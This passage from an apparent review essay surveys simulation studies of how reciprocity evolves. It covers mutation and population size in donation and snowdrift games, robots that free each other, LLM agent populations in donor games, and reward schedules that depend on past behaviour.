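To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to always-defect, always-cooperate and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. When helpers lost 0.7 points for every point the recipient gained, agents cooperated about 90% of the time at mutation rates between 2.5% and 6%. At rates below 0.4%, almost all of them defected almost all the time.

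Mutation helps at two points in the cycle. It keeps adding reciprocators to a population of defectors, so that eventually there are enough of them to benefit from meeting one another. It also keeps adding a few defectors to a cooperative population, which gives reciprocators an advantage over unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator loses c in every round, while this generous tit-for-tat loses it in only one round out of ten. Without defectors the two strategies earn the same, so unconditional cooperation can spread by chance.

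A further simulation supports this explanation. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always-cooperate with a second copy of always-defect, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Removing always-cooperate helped cooperation more than adding the second always-defect hurt it.

Tkadlec and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that people try new strategies far more often than the rare-mutation models assume. The results from those models may therefore reflect that assumption more than they reflect reciprocity.

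### Nowak's larger populations

Nowak's 2026 simulations extended this to much larger populations. In the earlier models, every agent played every other, which takes too long to compute with thousands of agents. Nowak had each agent choose one random partner per generation, so agents played two games each on average. Most games were endless, and an agent's payoff from a game was its average payoff per round.

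After the games, an agent that did not mutate copied a randomly chosen role model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βD/2)),

where D is the role model's lead in total payoff and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 10, an agent copies a role model that is 0.2 ahead 73% of the time, and one that is a full point ahead 99% of the time.

Mutation favoured extreme strategies. Each probability in a new strategy had a one-third chance of being almost 0, a one-third chance of being almost 1, and otherwise fell anywhere in between. About one in 81 new memory-one strategies was therefore nearly pure tit-for-tat. If all values had been equally likely, only about one in 160,000 would have had all four probabilities within 0.05 of tit-for-tat's.

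Nowak covered four types of game by giving each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, then varying the other two payoffs. When only one player cooperated, that player earned u and the defector earned 1 + v.

| Game | u | v | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Below 0 | Above 0 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | Above 0 | Above 0 | Do the opposite of the partner |
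| Stag hunt | Below 0 | Below 0 | Do the same as the partner |
| Harmony | Above 0 | Below 0 | Cooperate |

If u + v is greater than 1, a pair earns most when exactly one of them cooperates in each round. Otherwise, it earns most when both cooperate in every round.

With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.0001, many populations did badly, especially in donation games. With 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 0.01, agents that remembered one round reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony games, but in few of the snowdrift games. Agents that remembered two rounds reached it in nearly every game in a single set of runs. When payoffs were averaged over ten runs, they reached the maximum in all 289 games that Nowak tried.

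Some of these games were very unfavourable to cooperation. In donation games where the helper gave up about 0.95 of what the recipient gained, agents with two-round memory cooperated 54% of the time in a population of 100, 97% in a population of 1,000 and 99% in a population of 10,000.

At a cost of 0.99 and a selection intensity of 10, cooperation among agents with one-round memory failed completely in populations below about 2,500 and rose to about 91% with 100,000 agents. At a selection intensity of 100, a population of 1,000 was enough for cooperation.

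This may be because two cooperators at this cost earn only 0.01 more per round than two defectors. At an intensity of 10, an agent copies a role model with a lead of 0.01 just 51% of the time, so selection only weakly favors the higher earner. At 100, the agent copies that role model 62% of the time. But when Nowak raised the intensity to 10,000, cooperation survived only in a narrow range of high mutation rates. Agents then almost never copied anyone who had earned less, which made it harder to escape from defection.

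The effect of mutation also depended on population size. With 1,000 agents and a cost of 0.95, periods of cooperation lasted up to 50,000 generations at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, two and a half times as long as when mutation was almost absent. With 100 agents, more mutation only shortened periods of cooperation. Nowak attributes the difference to the variety of cooperative strategies that a large population can hold, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Mutation also shortened periods of defection in both populations, from around 100,000 generations to a few hundred, so it could still help the smaller population overall.

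The results can be compared directly, because all of them concern donation games:

| Source | Population and mutation | Cost as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| LaPorte and Nowak | Uniform, one challenger at a time | Cooperation prevails below about 0.23 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | 100 agents, extremely rare mutation | Little cooperation above 0.5 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | 100 or 200 agents, rate of 0.01 | High cooperation at some costs above 0.5 |
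| Nowak | 1,000 agents, rate of 0.01 | High cooperation at 0.95 |
| Nowak | 10,000 agents, rate of 0.001, strong selection | High cooperation up to 0.997 |

The studies also differ in how mutation works. When Nowak removed the preference for extreme strategies, many games no longer reached the maximum. García and Traulsen had already found, in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), that replacing uniform mutation with other reasonable schemes led to less cooperation. Nowak's mutants could have any of the possible strategies, whereas in nature a mutant usually resembles its parent. His simulations show that a simple process can produce cooperation under very poor payoffs, but a population that has to change in small steps may not reach it.

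A large population also cannot make up for short relationships. Nowak's main results concern endless games, and in the finite games he tried, δ was 0.999, which gives an average of 1,000 rounds. The usual threshold is δ ≥ c/b, so a cost of 0.95 requires relationships averaging at least 20 rounds, and a cost of 0.997 requires more than 300.

### Why one round of memory can miss turn-taking

The failures in snowdrift games occurred because populations had difficulty reaching turn-taking strategies from a random start. One-round memory is long enough for turn-taking. *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* proves that, for any payoffs, some memory-one strategy earns the maximum when it plays a copy of itself. In Nowak's simulations, populations that began with turn-taking strategies also kept them.

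Suppose a lone defector earns 4, a lone cooperator 2, two cooperators 1 each and two defectors nothing. A pair does best when one cooperates and the other defects, for an average of 3 each. Agents can arrange this in two ways:

- Under swapping, they exchange roles every round.
- Under holding, each keeps its role until a mistake upsets the arrangement, and they then choose at random until they have different roles again.

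Both arrangements average 3 in the long run, but holding is easy to exploit. A mutant that always defects while the roles are open nearly always gets the better role and earns close to 4. Once everyone does this, a mistake leaves both agents defecting until one gives in. They spend about half their time this way, so the average falls to 1.5.

Swapping cannot move the population out of this state. A swapping mutant cooperates but gets nothing when its partner doesn't take the next turn, so it earns only about 0.67 per round against these residents. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap".

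Random populations tend to evolve holding because it initially does better than swapping. Against random opponents, exactly one agent cooperates in 59% of rounds with a holding strategy, compared with 51% with a swapping strategy, and these rounds are worth more on average in a snowdrift game. With two-round memory, many versions of both arrangements earn the maximum and resist invaders, and populations always evolved one of them.

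The trap also depends on the reward schedule. Nowak found it only where a lone cooperator earns more than each of two cooperators. In the shared-benefit game described earlier, a second contribution may add little but never makes the first cooperator worse off, so one-round memory should be enough for agents to discover turn-taking. Agents that get in each other's way when both help would be more likely to need the longer memory.

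Strategies with two-round memory also did well in a much smaller simulation. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026) used 100 agents, Axelrod's payoffs, a mutation rate of 5% and mistakes in 2% of moves. Three strategies with two-round memory together made up 61% of the final population, and agents cooperated 81% of the time.

### Learning from the last few payoffs

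Agents can also differ in how much they remember when they compare strategies. Most models let them compare average payoffs over every round with every partner, even if they remember only one round while playing. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) tested the opposite extreme, in which agents compare only what each earned in its last round.

They simulated 100 agents with reactive strategies, rare mutations and games of 1,000 rounds on average:

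| Benefit relative to cost | Cooperation when agents compare full averages | Cooperation when they compare the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 37% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

A much larger benefit nearly doubled cooperation among agents with full records but raised it far less among the others, because a single payoff shows who did better in that round, not over the whole relationship. Among agents that forgive with probability g, a defector that has just been forgiven has earned b and looks more successful than a cooperator with b − c, while one that has not been forgiven has earned nothing and looks worse. In a long game where agents reliably copy whoever looks better, defectors therefore spread if g is above 1/2.

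The limit on forgiveness is therefore one half, whatever the values of b and c. With full averages, it is two thirds when b is three times c, and nine tenths when b is ten times c. Increasing the benefit allows more forgiveness only if agents compare enough rounds or partners to detect the increase.

When agents remembered just two payoffs, either from two rounds with one partner or from one round with each of two partners, cooperation came close to the level reached with full averages. When they used their average over a whole game with one partner, the limit on forgiveness was the same as with full records. These results suggest that Nowak's agents were not at a great disadvantage in comparing averages from only a game or two.

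### More exploiters, more reciprocity?

In the mutation studies, a few defectors helped reciprocity by giving agents a reason to be selective. *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies* (Romano, Saral and De Dreu, 2025) found a similar effect when some agents had more to gain from exploiting others.

Their 240 agents came in two types, which the researchers named after the philosophers Rousseau and Hobbes. In each case, the payoff depended on the agent's own type:

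| Outcome for the agent | Rousseauian | Hobbesian |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cooperates alone | 0 | 1 |
| It defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

In any single round, a Rousseauian does best by doing what its partner does, and a Hobbesian does best by doing the opposite. The agents could use five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, match their partner's last move, or reverse it. Strategies evolved separately within each type, but agents of both types met one another. Romano and colleagues varied the share of Hobbesians from 0% to 100% and ran each case 1,000 times.

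In a population made up only of Rousseauians, unconditional cooperation was the most successful strategy and matching did poorly. This was still true when a quarter of the population was Hobbesian. As Hobbesians became more common, matching took over among the Rousseauians, especially in long relationships. It became more common among them than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same five strategies.

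The Hobbesians themselves did not evolve reciprocity. In every mixture, their most successful strategy was to play the opposite of their partner's last move. A high risk of exploitation thus favoured reciprocity only among agents that had something to gain from mutual cooperation.

Part of the contrast also comes from the matching strategy's random first move, which often led two matchers to defect together or take turns. Between Rousseauians, a pair of matchers averages 1 per round, while two unconditional cooperators earn 2. When Romano and colleagues replaced the matching strategy with tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating, reciprocity did better among Rousseauians alone. Reciprocity was still particularly successful when there were many Hobbesians, so the main result does not depend on the random opening. But with only five strategies available, agents could not evolve more forgiving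 kinds of reciprocity.

### Comparing reward schedules

These results make it risky to judge a reward schedule from a single simulation. Raising the cost of helping from 0.1 to 0.95 of the benefit would cut cooperation from nearly full to almost none in a population of 100 with rare mutations, but would leave it close to its maximum among 10,000 agents with frequent mutation and two-round memory. A fair comparison needs to vary population size, mutation rate and memory along with the payoffs. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) likewise found that the mutation rate, memory and the rate at which agents were replaced could tip a population from cooperation to defection.

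The payoffs in these simulations stayed fixed as two agents kept interacting, so the results may not carry over to a repetition factor r below 1, which was not tested. When only the benefit falls, cooperation unravels because agents gain by stopping just before their partners do. Agents that remember only a round or two cannot time this by counting exchanges, so a longer memory could make cooperation harder to sustain in this case, even though it helps agents take turns in a snowdrift game.

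Frequent mutation might have the opposite effect. Tkadlec and colleagues describe a 2004 model by McNamara, Barta and Houston, in which two players know the maximum number of rounds and the game ends as soon as either defects. When mutations were rare, players evolved to defect early, as backward reasoning predicts. When mutations were common, players cooperated for longer, because there were always some partners willing to continue and a player that stopped early lost the chance to benefit from them. A falling benefit also tempts players to stop first, so a varied population might delay the breakdown of cooperation in that case too, although it could not make helping worthwhile once the benefit had dropped below the cost.

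## Does reciprocity evolve when agents must build the behaviour from scratch?

In most of the simulations described so far, one or a few mutations could turn a constant defector into a reciprocator. Animals and robots cannot change so easily. To return help, an animal has to notice that its partner is in trouble, reach it, do something useful and go back to feeding, and it has to do this only for partners that have helped before. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, tested whether such behaviour could evolve in simulated robots that started with random neural networks. It never did, although fully formed reciprocators did well in the same environment.

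### Robots that can free each other

Two robots shared an arena one metre square with two items of food. A robot ate an item by driving over it, and a new item then appeared elsewhere. Robots that ate more had more offspring. Occasionally a robot got stuck, changed colour from green to blue and could no longer feed. It took 2,000 time steps on average to break free alone, but 400 if its partner waited less than a centimetre away. The partner lost feeding time while it waited.

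Each pair stayed together for 20,000 steps, long enough for a robot that received no help to get stuck about five times. The robots avoided several difficulties that animals face, since each had only one partner to keep track of and could tell from the colour change when that partner needed help.

A small neural network drove each robot, linking 17 sensors to two wheels through nine intermediate neurons. Its 182 connection weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, were the robot's genes. No gene stood for "help" or "cooperate", so a robot could start helping only if mutations changed the way it steered.

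The first robots had no memory. In ten runs of 500 generations, robots with unrelated partners evolved to feed efficiently but hardly ever helped, while robots paired with clones of themselves helped often. Evolution could therefore produce the physical act of helping when it benefited relatives.

André and Nolfi then added a memory input, which recorded the share of times the partner had freed the robot when it was stuck. The input started at its maximum of 1, so a robot could begin by helping and stop if its partner did not help back. They ran ten more simulations of 2,000 generations each, with unrelated partners. The robots did not help significantly more than those without memory, and a partner's record of helping made no difference to how much they helped it.

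Ten failures are weak evidence by themselves. If each run had a one-in-four chance of producing reciprocity, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. The argument depends more on the control experiments.

### Would reciprocity have paid?

The network was capable of producing reciprocity. André and Nolfi checked this by fixing the memory input at 1 or 0 and giving robots extra offspring for helping when it was 1 and fewer for helping when it was 0. After 1,500 generations they had a robot, which they called Reciprocator, that helped only when its memory input was high.

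Reciprocity might also have brought no advantage. André and Nolfi bred two more robots for comparison, one that almost never helped (Selfish) and one that always did (Helper), and measured how much food each type collected with each kind of partner:

| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| **Reciprocator** | 147 | 203 | 173 |

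The table gives the reward schedule the arena produced. A robot loses 20 (152 − 132) by helping a Selfish partner, which gains 53 (205 − 152), so c/b is about 0.38. With a Helper partner, a robot gains only 7 by never helping. The game is therefore not a donation game, in which a robot would lose the same amount by helping either partner. The smaller loss with a Helper favours mutual help.

A Reciprocator collects 5 less than a Selfish robot when the partner is Selfish, and 13 more when the partner is a Reciprocator. It therefore earns more on average once Reciprocators make up more than about 27% of the population. André and Nolfi simulated evolution with these payoffs, letting a single mutation turn any of the three types into any other. A population of 100 alternated between mostly Selfish robots and mostly Reciprocators. A population of 10,000 settled into a stable mixture in which Reciprocators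 were the majority.

Finally, they returned to the evolving neural networks and added about one copy of Reciprocator per generation. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 of these runs, with fairly high levels of helping. So the reward schedule could support reciprocity and the networks could perform it, but mutation and selection had not produced it from selfish robots.

### The bootstrapping problem

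A few robots in the evolved populations helped more when their memory input was high, but all of them did poorly. Some were so strongly attracted to their partner that they neglected to feed, others collided with it and could not get away, and others helped inefficiently. Selection kept removing such robots as mutation produced them. In their commentary on the experiment, *Simulated robots and the evolution of reciprocity*, Greenfield and Meunier (2017) attribute reciprocity's failure to evolve largely to the loss of these intermediate forms before further mutations could occur.

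To see how far a selfish robot was from a good reciprocator, André and Nolfi bred for both efficient conditional helping and similarity to Selfish. The 62 reciprocating genomes they obtained differed from Selfish at 25 places on average, and the closest differed at 15.

A rough calculation shows why mutation could not cover that distance in a single birth. The genome stored each weight as eight binary digits, and each digit had a 1% chance of mutating, so a given weight changed in about 8% of births. The chance that 15 particular weights all change in the same birth is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the chance that they all change to the right values is lower still. The ten runs produced only about two million robots, far too few to make such a birth likely.

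Evolution usually overcomes such odds through small improvements. A robot that finds food slightly better has more offspring, and later mutations can improve its descendants further. Reciprocity faces a bootstrapping problem because it benefits a robot only when others already reciprocate. Selection therefore does not favour its first, imperfect forms and cannot refine them.

Evolving reciprocity from scratch is harder than the 27% invasion threshold alone would make it. In a small population, chance can sometimes raise the share of identical, fully formed reciprocators above such a threshold, as it did in the three-type simulation. This is much less likely when the reciprocators are few and imperfect, and each loses food in a different way.

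The figure of 15 is the shortest distance that one search found, and a shorter route may exist. The length of the route also matters less than whether the steps along it increase fitness. The robots evolved efficient feeding from random weights, which must have taken many mutations too.

André and Nolfi tried two ways around the problem:

- They started ten populations with Helpers, so that robots already knew how to help and needed only to become selective. With unrelated partners, helping declined rapidly before any robots evolved to make it conditional.
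- They paired robots with clones half the time for 1,000 generations, then with unrelated partners for another 1,000. Axelrod and Hamilton had suggested that animals with partners of varying relatedness might come to treat help as a sign of kinship, and so to return it. But the robots became too alike in how much they helped for this to distinguish kin from strangers.

Neither history gave an advantage to robots that helped conditionally. André has proposed a reward schedule that would, in which a little help evolves for selfish reasons and helping brings a larger return when the partner helps too. An agent that adjusts to its partner then benefits immediately. The shared-benefit game described earlier has this property when the second contribution adds sufficiently more benefit than the first. André and Nolfi left testing this idea with robots to future work.

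They also acknowledge that their results come from one robotic setting and do not prove that reciprocity can never evolve, since it has evolved in humans and some other species. Greenfield and Meunier likewise note that those rare cases still need an explanation.

### Why simpler networks succeeded

Neural networks can evolve reciprocity when the task is more abstract. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), populations of 50 networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift game for 50,000 generations. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutations could add or remove neurons, including some that retained information from earlier rounds. Each extra neuron reduced fitness, to represent the burden of a larger brain.

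Strategies resembling tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift emerged from random networks. Many based their choices on more than the last round. Some retaliated only after two or more defections, and others gave up on partners that nearly always defected. Cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles, as in the simulations with short strategy lists.

The payoffs made reciprocity easy to evolve. In the prisoner's dilemma (T = 7, R = 6, P = 2, S = 1), an agent receives 6 or 7 when its partner cooperates and 1 or 2 when its partner defects. A single neuron that responds to payoffs above about 4 can therefore detect the partner's last move, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. Cooperating also required no skill, so a network could become slightly more likely to cooperate after a high payoff without losing its ability to eat or starting to bump into its partner.

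Two other differences made it easier for reciprocity to evolve in McNally and colleagues' study. Its payoffs amount to a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, plus 2 points for everyone in each round, so the cost-to-benefit ratio was only 0.2. Each run also produced 2.5 million agents, over ten times as many as a run of the robot experiment. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two studies how much of the robots' failure was due to the difficulty of the behaviour.

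Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, made a closer comparison using robots in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner. A hare was worth 50 to the robot that caught it. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were present when it was killed, and nothing to a robot that hunted it alone. Populations of 20 robots evolved to hunt hares before the researchers added stags.

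When a single gene decided whether an individual hunted hares or stags, all 30 populations switched to stags. If every hunt takes equally long, stag hunters do better than hare hunters once there are three of them in a population of 20, and three can easily arise by chance. When a neural network controlled the hunters, cooperative hunting evolved in only one of 30 runs, and even in that run stags made up less than 30% of the prey.

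The robots had to switch prey and also reach the same animal as their partner. Successful pairs circled each other, which kept each robot in the other's view as both moved towards a stag. Circling helps a robot little if its partner does not circle too. The bootstrapping problem therefore affects mutually profitable cooperation as well as reciprocity.

Bernard and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time:

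| Change | Result in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| A stag caught alone is worth 50 | Two populations switched fully to stags, and three more caught mostly stags |
| Partners are clones | Four switched to cooperative hunting, and in two more stags were over 75% of the prey |
| 6 prey in the arena instead of 18 | In nine, stags were over 30% of the prey |
| 30 prey in the arena | Cooperation did not evolve |

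The first change removed the risk of hunting stags, yet 25 of the 30 populations continued to hunt alone and took both kinds of prey. Reducing the number of prey left every reward the same but made two robots more likely to reach the same animal by chance. A large reward for cooperation cannot influence selection until agents cooperate at least occasionally, and the environment can affect whether they do so as much as the payoffs can.

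### Telling reciprocity from its look-alikes

When behaviour evolves freely, it may be unclear whether agents are reciprocating. Two robots that often free each other might be responding to past help, helping anyone they see, or bumping into each other by chance. André and Nolfi distinguished between these possibilities by changing one thing at a time.

The researchers measured accidental help by making the stuck partner invisible. Among the robots without memory, those that had evolved with clones helped at a rate of 0.151 when they could see the partner and 0.039 when they could not, so they were seeking it out. Those that had evolved with unrelated partners helped at a rate of 0.006 when they could see the partner and 0.042 when they could not, so they were avoiding it, probably because collisions could trap them. Without this test, the little help they gave might have looked like a weak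 tendency to cooperate.

To test for reciprocity, André and Nolfi compared how much each robot helped with its memory input at the maximum and at the minimum. Only a reciprocator should help less when the memory changes but the partner's need does not. In agents whose memory an experimenter can't set directly, a partner that never helps provides a similar test, as in the snowdrift game earlier:

| Agent | Memory changed from "helped" to "not helped" | Partner hidden | Partner that never helps |
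|---|---|---|---|
| Helps by accident | No change | No change | Still helps by accident |
| Helps anyone in need | No change | Helps less | Keeps helping |
| Reciprocates | Helps less | Helps less | Stops helping |

Records of who helped whom are a poor substitute for these tests. Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, simulated 50 agents that did not track the help they gave or received. At each step, every agent looked at a random group of others and helped the one most like itself on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1 or, in a second version, the nearest one. Some pairs still exchanged a lot of help and others almost none, and agents gave more help to partners who gave them more.

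This happened because similarity and distance are mutual. If B is one of the agents most like A, A is likely to be one of those most like B, so each will often choose the other. Researchers had proposed this mechanism to explain balanced exchanges among animals with limited mental abilities.

Campennì and Schino then added selfish agents, which never helped but could still receive help. In each generation, the lowest-scoring fifth of the population died without offspring and the highest-scoring fifth reproduced twice. Selfish agents always won, even when they began as 5 agents out of 50 and each act gave the receiver 50 times what the actor lost. Raising the benefit did not change this because selfish agents received as much help on average as helpers did. Over the 1,000 steps of a generation, a helper gave up 1,000 units that a selfish agent kept, however large the benefit.

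Balanced giving can therefore arise without reciprocity, but in this model it could not survive competition. Campennì and Schino call their conclusion provisional because simulations cannot cover every case and they simulated only help that was a net loss to the actor.

### Agents that can already work out what others want

The bootstrapping problem is smaller if agents already have most of the abilities that reciprocity needs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers what kind of partner it has. It adds its partner's payoff to its own, weighted by its estimate of the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It starts this estimate at one half and updates it by Bayes' rule after each move.

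If helping costs c and gives the partner b, this agent helps when its confidence in its partner, multiplied by b, exceeds c. Its confidence must therefore exceed the familiar ratio c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one-third. The agent's initial confidence is higher, so it begins by helping.

Suppose, for example, that one move in twenty goes wrong, and that a partner who is not a Bayesian Reciprocator is equally likely to be selfish or to help everyone. If the partner refuses to help at the first opportunity, the agent's belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls from 50% to 9%, and the agent stops helping. If the partner helps once and then refuses, the belief returns to 50%, because a selfish partner would probably not have helped the first time. The agent treats the refusal as a likely mistake and keeps helping. Generous tit-for-tat would forgive both refusals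 with the same probability.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let the Bayesian Reciprocator compete in games where the costs, benefits and number of options changed every time. In populations of ten, it became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, it outcompeted tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, Forgiver and other strategies under most conditions tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were errors, but the Bayesian Reciprocator remained the most successful at two to three times that error rate.

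These results show that the ability to infer a partner's motives can benefit an agent, but they do not show that evolution would create it. The researchers programmed the inference, and one mutation could turn a selfish agent into a complete Bayesian Reciprocator. They also applied no penalty for the extra computation, while McNally and colleagues penalised every neuron.

### Populations of language models

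Language models such as Claude and GPT start with even more, since they can describe a strategy in words and their training text may well include discussions of tit-for-tat. Experiments with them test which strategies spread among agents that already understand reciprocity.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early example. Twelve agents running on the same model played 12 rounds of a donor game in which the receiver got twice what the donor gave up. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations. No two agents met twice, so it tested indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Donors saw what the receiver had given in the previous round and some of what its earlier partners had given.

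Donations rose over the generations in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Resources fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two unsuccessful ones with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a minimum level of initial cooperation. Such a threshold would resemble those for tit-for-tat, but five runs are too few to establish one.

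Selection may not have caused the increase in donations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so donations could have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) studies selection among language-model agents in a different setting and addresses this possibility by adding a condition without selection.

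*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to the incentives for indirect reciprocity. Its agents also never met the same partner twice, but they learned about others only through public messages, or gossip, from agents who had been helped or refused. In an endless donation game without gossip, where refusing to help could not hurt an agent later, four models designed for step-by-step reasoning never helped. With gossip, they helped in 69% to 100% of rounds. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused even with gossip.

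Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected. The others helped it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated, which is the response that the test with a constant defector is designed to detect. This experiment involved no selection, so it shows how the models adapt within a game rather than what would evolve.

Models can also reciprocate directly when partners meet repeatedly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Repetition made cooperation possible, but the models cooperated much less when they faced a variety of partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection for higher payoffs, cooperation increased under repetition and the other arrangements they tested, such as reputations and binding contracts.

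*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) examined selection among strategies that language models wrote for Axelrod's payoffs. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three kinds of prompt. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until only one of these attitudes remained. When the three attitudes began in equal numbers and agents made no mistakes, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two.

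Mistakes and a mostly aggressive starting population removed most of this advantage. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 67% expected if selection had made no difference. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that a study with hundreds of agents found worse outcomes with newer models, and leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the disagreement.

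## Can rewards be designed or evolved to produce reciprocity?

The robots that failed to evolve reciprocity had to adapt to the rewards in their arena. A designer can change those rewards, and evolution can change how agents value what happens to them. Both can produce a lot of cooperation, but much of it is not reciprocity. The easiest way to get agents to help is to make helping worthwhile whatever the partner does, and then they have no reason to favor partners who help them back.

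### Benefits that depend on past behaviour

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) simulated players who lost 1 point each time they helped a partner. The partner gained 2 points if both players had cooperated in the previous round and 1.2 if either had defected. Populations soon evolved almost full cooperation, but they cooperated little when the benefit stayed at 2 or at 1.2 throughout.

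Defectors lose twice under this rule, because their partners may retaliate and because any help they still receive is worth less. Win-stay lose-shift shows how the losses add up. Suppose two players using it are cooperating, and one of them defects once and then follows the rule again. Over the next three rounds, starting with the defection, that player earns:

| Benefit of help | Defects once | Keeps cooperating |
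|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Always 1.2 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2, but 1.2 after a defection | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 3 |

With high benefit b₁ and low benefit b₂, defecting gives no advantage as long as 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. A lower b₂ makes this condition easier to satisfy. The designer can therefore stabilise cooperation by lowering the benefit available after a defection, without raising what cooperators earn.

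A high benefit is not enough to produce cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight rules in which the number of cooperators in one round determines the benefit in the next. Players spent more time at the high benefit than at the low one under six of these rules, but cooperation evolved under only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the high benefit and mutual defection to the low one. Cooperation evolved whether the benefit was high or low after only one player defected.

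Cooperation also depends on how quickly the benefit falls when players defect. In a version with four players and five levels of benefit, players cooperated 90% of the time when any defection reduced the benefit to its lowest level at once. They cooperated 77% of the time when the benefit fell gradually with the number of defectors, and 68% when it dropped only after more of them had defected. When the benefit stayed at its highest level regardless of what players did, they cooperated only 15% of the time.

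Agents may also need to see the current benefit. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a game in which any defection when the benefit was 1.8 reduced it to 1.3 for one round, after which it returned to 1.8 whatever the players did. Agents evolved to cooperate when they could see the benefit and mostly defected when they could not.

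The difference is how long agents can punish defection. When agents cannot see the benefit, two win-stay lose-shift players resume cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Defecting once then earns 1.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.6 over three rounds, more than the 2.4 from steady cooperation. Agents that could see the benefit evolved a variant that resumes cooperation only while the benefit is low, which adds a second round of mutual defection. Defecting once then earns 1.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 over four rounds, less than the 3.2 from steady cooperation.

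In the games that Kleshnina and colleagues compared, agents usually cooperated more when they could see the current benefit of cooperation. In one game, however, the low benefit lasted until at least one player cooperated, and agents cooperated more when they could not see the benefit. Ordinary win-stay lose-shift was stable in that game, but agents that could see the benefit drifted into slightly different strategies, which defectors occasionally exploited.

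### Why a large enough gap makes any cooperative strategy stable

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that take turns. Helping cost 1 and gave the partner a benefit of 2, or only 1.5 if the partner had just defected. In populations of 50 with rare mutations, agents cooperated 48% of the time under this rule, compared with 28% when the benefit was fixed at 2 and 13% when it was fixed at 1.5.

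If the gap between the two benefits is larger than the cost of helping, the rule has a much stronger effect. Suppose two agents interact indefinitely, and call the benefits b_H (high) and b_L (low):

1. An agent that helps pays c, and its partner's next act is worth at most b_H to it.
2. An agent that refuses pays nothing, but its partner's next act is worth at most b_L.
3. No agent can therefore average more than the larger of b_H − c and b_L, whoever its partner is.
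4. If b_H − b_L is greater than c, the larger of these is b_H − c, which is what two steady cooperators already earn.

A mutant cannot do better than that, so any strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation is stable, even one that always cooperates. With a fixed benefit, some cooperative strategies are always too forgiving to be stable. At b = 2 and c = 1, these make up at least one in nine of the cooperative memory-one strategies, according to Sun and colleagues' formula.

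The condition also matches the result from Geng and colleagues given earlier, which required the weight on future rewards to exceed c divided by the gap. In an endless game that weight is 1, so the gap must exceed c. The gap in the simulations was only 0.5, half the cost, so the 48% came from a schedule well short of what this guarantee requires.

A stable strategy may still have trouble getting started. With b_H = 3, b_L = 1.5 and c = 1, an agent's long-run average is:

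| | Partner always helps | Partner never helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Always help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Never help** | 1.5 | 0 |

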